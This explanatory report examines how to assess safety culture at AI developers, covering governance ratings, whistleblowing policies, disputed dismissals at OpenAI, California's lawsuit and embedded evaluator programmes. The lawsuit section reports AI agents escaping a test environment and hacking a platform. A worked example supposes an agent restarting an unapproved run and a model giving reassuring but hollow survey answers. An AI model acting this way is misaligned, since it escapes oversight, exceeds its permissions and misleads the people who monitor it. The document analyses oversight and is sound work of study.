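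The panel's comments can be more informative than its grades. For example, it found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise the company) and suppressing dissent in other ways. Comparing a policy with the company's conduct gives much better evidence about culture than reading the policy alone.

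In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked only at documents, scoring the published frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The governance criteria cover risk culture as well as decision-making, audit and board oversight. Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

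Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive risk officer. For every score, the researchers looked for supporting sentences in the company's own framework and quoted them. Anthropic's framework described a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related role and scored 25% each, while the median score was 0%. Anthropic's score is therefore good evidence that it has written about the position, but not evidence of whether the person who holds it has ever stopped a training run.

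A criterion on risk culture has the same weakness. The AI developer could raise its score by adding a paragraph saying everyone is free to challenge decisions, even if nobody dares to. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that commitments on paper may not match practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was.

Low scores can also mislead, because a company may have a strict internal review and leave it out of its framework. California law gives companies a reason to do so. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a cautious lawyer might therefore make its promises vaguer.

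Anthropic comes first in both ratings, but the ratings are not independent. The Index assesses safety frameworks under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues use, and both ratings draw on what companies publish.

### The European Union's measure on risk culture

The European Union comes closer to asking what staff think. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risks" of large-scale harm. Companies can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing these risks.

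The Code, which dates from July 2025, includes a measure on healthy risk culture in its safety and security chapter. The measure's examples of signs of such a culture include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions about risk, and internal reports that lead to action. Another is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so, and are familiar with the company's framework.

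Such a survey would cover psychological safety and knowledge of the rules, but not whether a team would delay a run. The Code offers the survey only as an example, so a company can follow the measure without surveying anyone. It does not specify questions, a response rate or a pass mark, and it does not require signatories to publish their results.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A signature commits a company to promoting a healthy risk culture, but outsiders can't learn from it what staff would say about that culture. If a signatory did publish a survey result, readers would also need the response rate.

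### Policies for raising concerns

Written policies at least show what a company promises to people who speak up. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct, such as breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies, from AI safety concerns, which are good-faith worries that a model or product could cause harm. Employees can report either anonymously through an "Integrity Line", and the compliance team can reply without learning who they are. OpenAI prohibits retaliation and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first.

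OpenAI handles the two kinds of report differently. After a report of misconduct, it aims to reply within two business days, look into the facts, and provide an update within 30 days. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It may then take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

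Suppose the AI developer had the same policy. A researcher who reported that a colleague had deliberately started a run before approval could expect an investigation. If she reported instead that an approved safety case relied on a weak test, she could expect only a check on whether the decision-makers knew enough. The difference is reasonable because experts can honestly disagree about a test. But the weak test may be more dangerous, and she would be less sure of getting a prompt answer about it.

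The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who raise concerns, reviewed OpenAI's previous whistleblowing policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. It praised the new deadlines, although they appear only in the section on misconduct. But it found no right of appeal, no clear legal force behind the ban on retaliation, and no figures on how the reporting channel performs. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether staff use the channel or whether using it changes anything.

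In January 2026, AIWI called this the most comprehensive policy published by any frontier AI company. Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. Six months later, the Future of Life Institute's panel could still judge Meta's policy, perhaps because Meta had answered the institute's questions about it.

AIWI warns insiders that reporting a concern inside the company can be risky. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure does not measure the risk of reporting internally. If 95% of whistleblowers reported internally, they would make up 95% of the cases even if reporting elsewhere were just as risky.

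A policy's exceptions also matter. OpenAI lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The policy names only government bodies as outside authorities, so a researcher who discusses a safety problem with an independent research group is in a much less certain position than one who reports it to a government body.

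### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Contacts of this kind became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information.

All three have since given their own accounts, which appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked company secrets. He denies leaking any. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that examined OpenAI's records on the Hugging Face hack. He said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in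 writing. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints OpenAI's reply in full. The company said that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had mentioned. It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private.

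Outsiders cannot settle this. OpenAI has the records of its investigation but also has a reputation to protect, and the researchers know what they did but may not know everything the investigators found.

Even a justified dismissal can harm safety climate, which consists of what staff perceive, by frightening colleagues who do not know the reasons for it. The researchers wrote in an open letter that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI says that critical debates about safety happen there every day. An anonymous staff survey taken before the dismissals and repeated afterwards with the same questions would be far better evidence than either statement.

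The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a passage in which the three wrote that until then "We could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their employer, so this deserves some weight. But they may have remembered the earlier period too fondly because they wanted to show how much had changed.

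### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied major launches. In October he published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", as cursdeguvernare.ro's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* reports.

Robinson objects mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds its problems and improves the safeguards. He argues that this approach guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted from the essay in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power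 plants*).

Some of Robinson's observations are more useful to an assessor than the word "broken". According to VirasoroVirtual's *Renuncia un empleado de seguridad de OpenAI y denuncia una cultura rota* (2026), he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of flying planes safely or running nuclear reactors. One employee could easily miss such a colleague in a large company, but OpenAI could check the claim against its hiring records. He also wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. In the readiness questionnaires' terms, this is a lack of capacity, which would hinder a new safety-case process even if everyone wanted one.

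OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, answered that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also listed improvements in security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators. These measures matter, but a company could take all of them and still leave its staff no time to question how it works.

Robinson's account and the dismissed researchers' letter may both be accurate, because people at a company can argue freely about safety without changing the launch schedule. Critics of NASA's return to flight similarly complained that there was more talking but not much more listening.

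Robinson was well placed to see how launches worked, but he chose to leave and had hired a public relations firm. Neither fact makes his account false, and he insisted that the decision to speak was his own. It is still one person's account, and Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* and Simon's (2026) NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, repeat it without adding other witnesses.

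### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state alleges this "based on information and belief", which means it believes the claims but does not know them first-hand. No court has ruled on them, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports.

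The attorney general infers the culture from its results, which is difficult to do from a single accident. One allegation is that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the hack that agents had escaped the test environment. An assessor would need to know which happened. If staff saw the signs and carried on, that would suggest that speed came first. If nobody saw them, the cause might be poor monitoring tools, although a company can also neglect those because of its priorities. Another allegation, that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, would be direct evidence of low fidelity if the state proved it.

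The complaint also reports that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders can't calculate a rate from this figure without knowing the number of tests. As with near-miss reports, a high count may also mean that the company searched its records thoroughly.

OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Even if other labs have the same problem, that is a weak defence of OpenAI's culture, since a whole industry can put speed first.

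Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery in the lawsuit, when each side has to hand over documents, could give a fuller account of what happened. Internal messages from before the hack would be especially valuable evidence because the people who wrote them were not writing for a court. A settlement could keep these messages private.

### Comparing the developers

Evidence about other developers is uneven too. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving. In September, California's attorney general said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over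 Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Two of xAI's co-founders also left in February. They posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk, who runs the company, implied that he had pushed them out. Tech Brew (2026) describes both versions, neither of which contains much about safety.

| Developer | Governance grade, July 2026 | Published policy on raising concerns, January 2026 | Other public evidence |
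|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | On breaches of its safety framework | Sharma's letter; the attorney general's inquiry |
| OpenAI | C | Covers misconduct and AI safety concerns | Robinson's essay; disputed dismissals; California's lawsuit |
| Google DeepMind | C− | None | The Index's panel could not tell who can halt a release without the executives |
| Meta | D+ | None | Enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement |
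| xAI | F | None | The Index's panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team |

The last column can't be used to rank the companies. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 employees. At one, 300 have serious concerns about safety, but legal agreements and fear keep all but three of them (1%) silent. At the other, only 60 have serious concerns, but six of them (10%) speak out. Counting public critics would make the second company look twice as bad, although it has a fifth as many worried employees. Meta's non-disparagement agreement is a reason to be especially cautious about interpreting silence there.

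Staff who speak in public are an unrepresentative sample. Those who feel strongly are more likely to resign and write an essay, and journalists are more likely to report an employee's warning than an employee's contentment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office has also asked anyone with relevant information about OpenAI to come forward. That request will mostly attract people who have seen something go wrong. Staff who stay have the opposite bias, because they may own shares, hope for promotion or fear dismissal.

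Departures can even improve a company's own survey results, because losing critics raises the average in the same way as hiring more satisfied staff.

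## Running an assessment inside an AI developer

Researchers were writing about the safety culture of AI companies before the incidents of 2026. In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim wrote that such a culture would be hard to build because the field had no agreement on which risks come first and no standard safety practices, and because cultures are hard to change. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues suggested that a developer might have to give regulators evidence about its culture, or get a high enough score from independent assessors. They pointed to the IAEA's review teams, groups of international experts who assess a nuclear plant with much the same mix of methods as an IAEA self-assessment.

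The proposal includes no questionnaire or pass mark. A pass mark would probably influence the answers, because an engineer who knows that a low score could stop the company's next model has a reason to hide problems from the assessors. Staff have less reason to hide problems when the company is looking for weak points before it introduces a new process.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published a full assessment of its safety culture. Anthropic can evidently survey and interview its staff, but the research it has published on them is about their use of AI. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 employees and interviewed 53 about Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Exame's *Melhora do trabalho de engenheiros por IA é comprovada pela Anthropic* (2025). Some said they talked less with colleagues because they now took technical questions to the AI first. That could make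 a culture survey less accurate, because someone who seldom talks to their team has to guess what "people in my team" would do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic also ran an internal survey on model use and summarised it in a risk report.

Quick polls are a poor substitute for a careful assessment. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as normal. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little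 effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A Slack poll on whether a team would delay a run would have the same weaknesses.

### Planning the assessment

Suppose the AI developer's safety-case rule takes effect on 1 March. All the figures in this worked example are invented.

The head of research is responsible for the runs that the rule would delay, and the head of safety would gain influence from the rule, so neither should commission the assessment. A board committee commissions it instead and hires an outside firm to collect and keep the answers. The board may also prefer good news, especially before a sale of shares, so the committee promises in advance to show staff the results.

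The firm invites everyone whose work affects large training runs, 400 people in all:

- **Research:** three training teams, for language (60 people), coding (64) and video (36), who write the safety cases and want their runs to start.
- **Safety:** 24 people, some of whom review the cases.
- **Infrastructure:** 70 engineers who release the computing time.
- **Product:** 90 people who plan releases and promise dates to customers.
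- **Contractors:** 56 people who prepare data and build test environments.

A random sample would save little effort and would shrink groups that are already small. Contractors are easy to forget, and NASA's consultants left them out of the survey after the Columbia accident. Contractors may notice problems that employees miss, but they also have more reason to keep quiet, because a company can end a contract more easily than a job.

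The survey has two parts. Questions about general safety climate go out in early December, before management announces the rule. Questions about the rule follow in mid-January, a week after the announcement, with a short description of who has to do what and by when.

### Eight draft items

The form begins by defining safety as the prevention of severe harm from a model while the company trains, uses or releases it. People answer on the usual five-point agreement scale or choose "don't know". The December part has three items:

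1. If someone raised a serious safety question about a run, the people who set release dates would accept a delay.
2. People in my team respect a colleague who asks to delay a run.
3. I can see other teams' safety results when they matter for my work.

The January part has five:

4. People in my team will hold a large training run until its safety case has approval, even if the release is late.
5. People in my team expect safety cases to reveal dangers that our present tests miss.
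6. People in my team can do their part of a safety case properly in the time allowed.
7. My director would defend a two-week delay to a run.
8. When an AI agent starts or extends a run for my team, a person first checks that the run has approval.

The second item covers fear of looking naive as well as fear of punishment, and the fifth covers doubts about safety cases themselves.

The firm then tests the items by interviewing 12 employees, at least two from each of the five groups, who explain aloud how they understand each statement. Infrastructure engineers take "hold" to mean pausing a run already under way, so the firm changes the fourth item to "will keep a large training run from starting". Two researchers do not count continuing an old run as starting a new one, which reveals a loophole in the rule itself. Management can close it before March by stating that a continuation counts as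 a start.

Four hundred people in such different jobs are too few to test convincingly which items belong together, so the firm reports each item separately instead of adding them into a readiness score. Product staff do not start or review runs, so they skip the fourth, sixth and eighth items.

### The decision rule

Before the first question goes out, the committee writes down what it will do with the results:

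- From 1 March, a software lock withholds computing time from every large run without approval, whatever the survey shows.
- A team counts as committed if at least 80% of its members agree with the fourth item, and as able if at least 80% agree with the sixth. People who do not answer count as not agreeing.
- Management responds to each team as in the table of commitment and efficacy: the team goes ahead, gets help, gets a hearing or gets a simpler process.
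- If a team is not ready, its run moves to a later date. It does not start without a safety case.
- If fewer than 70% of a group answer, its scores do not count and the firm relies on interviews.
- If the scores conflict with the computer logs, the logs decide.

No study supports 80% as the right threshold. Its advantage is that managers cannot reduce it to 55% after seeing that an important team scored 59%.

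### What the assessment finds

The percentages in the table are shares of everyone invited.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Agree that a run would wait | Agree that they can do their part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language team | 60 | 55 | 49 (82%) | 24 (40%) |
| Coding team | 64 | 60 | 38 (59%) | 53 (83%) |
| Video team | 36 | 33 | 30 (83%) | 29 (81%) |
| Safety | 24 | 23 | 22 (92%) | 6 (25%) |
| Infrastructure | 70 | 63 | 58 (83%) | 57 (81%) |
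| Contractors | 56 | 21 | 17 (30%) | 12 (21%) |

The video team can go ahead. The language team is willing but doubts its ability, and the coding team is confident in its ability but unwilling. Only a quarter of the safety staff think they can do their part in time. In the December survey, only 36 of the 90 product staff (40%) agreed that the people who set release dates would accept a delay. That is a bad sign because many product staff help set those dates.

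The firm next interviews 42 people, six from each of the seven groups, chosen at random so that managers cannot pick agreeable colleagues. In the coding team, four of the six say that adversarial testing would find more dangers than a written argument. The other two say that their director has promised a customer the new model by 20 March. Explaining the rule better would not solve either problem. The firm also learns from contractors that the invitation went to company email accounts that many of them seldom open.

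The company's records also show how teams have behaved in the past. Its existing safety framework requires a risk checklist before each large run. Over the last 20 runs, the language team finished the checklist on time for eight of nine, the video team for three of four, and the coding team for two of seven. These records would have been enough to predict trouble in the coding team without a survey, but they don't explain the cause. They also don't show that the language team lacks confidence, because nobody there has ever written a safety case.

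The committee gives the language team a specialist writer and an example based on a past run. It lets the coding team use adversarial test results as the main evidence in its safety cases, and the chief executive warns the customer that the model may be late. The safety department can review two cases a month, but the company has planned four large runs for March. Unless other departments lend it reviewers, at least two of those runs have to move to another month.

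### Counting adoption

The developer can measure adoption by the share of large runs that started with an approved case, the exceptions that leaders granted, and the objections that teams resolved. In the first six months, the developer logged 16 large runs. Twelve started with an approved case, three started under an exception, and one got past the lock because an engineer had registered it as a small experiment. The adoption rate is therefore 75%. Counting the exceptions as compliance would raise it to 94%.

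For each exception, the company should record who asked, who agreed and why. Leaders approved three of the four requests they received, two of them from the coding team in the week before a release. Teams may learn from this that asking for an exception is easier than waiting. The developer should also count runs just below the size threshold. If five runs fall between 90% and 100% of the threshold, compared with one in the previous six months, teams may be splitting large runs.

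The dissent reports on the 12 approved runs contain 48 objections. Thirty (63%) received a substantive answer before the run started, and nine of those led the team to change the run or its tests. Someone outside the training team has to judge which answers were substantive, because the team would probably judge them generously.

A year after each part of the survey, the firm repeats the items with the same wording. Agreement that a run would wait has risen from 59% to 80% in the coding team, but only three of its six runs started with an approved case. In the video team, agreement has fallen from 83% to 72%, although all four of its runs waited. Under the decision rule, only the coding team needs attention. The drop in the video team is worth discussing, but enthusiasm often fades after a new process starts, as it did in the Seattle workplaces.

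### Obstacles particular to AI developers

The people whose opinions matter most may be too few to survey anonymously. If five of the 24 safety staff do all the reviewing, the developer can publish a result for the department but not for the five. It can interview them instead and pass on only the points that each of them approves. Five developers with five reviewers each could also ask them the same questions and pool the answers. Each developer would then learn whether reviewers in general feel overworked, though not whether its own do.

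Owning shares and working under secrecy rules both discourage staff from answering candidly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. This gives staff who own shares more reason to fear a leak of the survey results. Staff may also wonder whether answering an outside firm's questions about an unreleased model counts as a leak, which is an understandable worry after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI. The developer should state in writing that answering the survey breaks no confidentiality rule, and the firm should avoid questions that staff can't answer without revealing technical secrets.

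Courts can demand the answers too. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant documents, so it may be unable to keep a later promise to delete the survey. It is safer never to collect names and to decide, before any dispute arises, when the raw answers will be deleted. Some lawyers may suggest running the assessment through the legal department so that attorney–client privilege might keep it out of court. This may not work, and it could stop the company from sharing the results with staff. It could also keep the survey from outside evaluators. Anthropic, for example, excludes legally privileged material from what it shows METR.

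High turnover quickly makes a baseline less useful. If 60 of the 400 people leave within a year and 200 join, the company has 540 staff, and only 340 of them (63%) could have answered the first survey. The company should report results for those 340 separately from results for the newcomers. It could track the same people more precisely by giving everyone a code, but employees may not believe that a code keeps them anonymous.

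Reorganisations can make a baseline out of date within months. If management moves 20 people from the coding team to the video team, the next score for "the video team" will be for a different group. The outside firm should keep a list of who was on each team when the survey ran, so that it can calculate later results for both the old and the new structure. Repeating two or three of the items right after a reorganisation would also give the new teams a starting point.

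AI agents are a newer obstacle because they do part of the work but do not answer surveys. METR found that Anthropic's staff used AI mainly as an assistant, but Infobae reports that METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. At the developer in the example, an agent with permission to restart failed jobs might restart a run at night after its approval had expired. Everyone on the team could still truthfully agree with a survey statement that people there would wait for approval. The logs therefore have to show whether a person or an agent started each run. The company can also tell an agent to start an unapproved run in a test environment and see whether the lock stops it.

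Giving the questionnaire to the agents would not help much, because a model can give reassuring answers without behaving accordingly. Agents may also write some of the documents. If the same model drafts the safety case and the dissent report, it may miss the same danger in both, so the developer should record which parts AI wrote and count objections from people separately.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

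A company that assesses itself can ignore the result or keep it secret. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. In the negotiations, the two sides had also discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, to protect trade secrets. It is unclear whether either company adopted this. Having an employee present would make culture interviews unreliable, since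 few people will admit to fearing management while a colleague listens.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

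METR's access is the highest of three tiers. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR has roughly the same publication rights as the middle tier, along with employee-like access.

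In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that those banks have whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Other security specialists in the article welcomed the programme. Six people is not unreasonably few for a culture assessment, since an IAEA team usually has 8 to 12 members, but METR's researchers already have other work.

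METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three subjects: whether models are misaligned, whether the company would catch an agent doing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up research. METR did not come to Anthropic to study the company's culture, but its researchers could still learn a lot about it. They could compare a safety document with what the team actually did, or hear from an engineer that nobody reads the objections, though they could not tell how many employees agree with that engineer.

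The public also may not see the evidence, even when assessors have access inside the company. For METR's earlier report on the pace of Anthropic's research, which was separate from the embedded programme, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details could show rivals how to go faster (ETV Bharat prints his statement). That is a fair reason to withhold training methods, but it would be a weak reason to withhold a finding that staff are afraid to object, since that finding would not help a rival train a better model.

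### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that the assessments also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US president and AI companies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The tasks differ:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
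- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception.
- METR looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a separate test of its monitoring.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's terms are the most relevant to culture because they cover conversations with staff. Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions,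 according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes.

Attestation can work for technical facts, but it works badly for culture. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days in October, OpenAI can check its records and confirm this. If the same engineer says that colleagues are afraid to write honest dissent reports, OpenAI would have to attest to its own employees' fear, and Apollo could hardly prove the claim without quoting more employees.

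Letting the company choose the interviewees also removes the main safeguard against a misleading picture. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers have serious concerns. Assessors who interview ten at random have only about a 10% chance of meeting none of the 20, but a company that picks the ten can avoid them all. OpenAI may choose people only because they know the subject, but the assessors cannot tell from the interviews whether it did.

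Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She says that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, and that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise.

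OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not pre-approved and can request a statement about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Even if they do, that access is of little use for finding out whether staff feel able to delay a run.

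Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, but *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists safety-case documentation among the material Transluce may review. No survey could replace this documentation. Transluce's staff could see whether the arguments are specific to each run or copied from the last one. They would also need approval and start times to find out whether runs waited for approval, and it is unclear whether they will get them. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI. However, the board committee that oversees safety will receive the full report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to that committee.

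The table shows what each programme might find out about culture if its evaluators looked for it.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Are the safety documents any good? | Probably, from internal documents | Yes, for the safety cases that Transluce sees |
| Do runs wait for approval? | Perhaps, if METR can see the logs | Perhaps for the one run that METR studies |
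| Are staff afraid to object? | Some may say so, as they would to a colleague | Approved staff may say so, but publication usually needs attestation |
| How common is that fear? | No, without a survey or random interviews | No, without a survey or random interviews |

Either company could fill the last gap with little effort. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and evaluators could choose the interviewees at random. If a fifth of the staff shared a concern, 30 interviews would almost certainly include at least one of them. But if six of the 30 said they were afraid to object, the true share could be from about 8% to 39%. That range is too wide to track changes from year to year, but the result would be a good reason to survey everyone.
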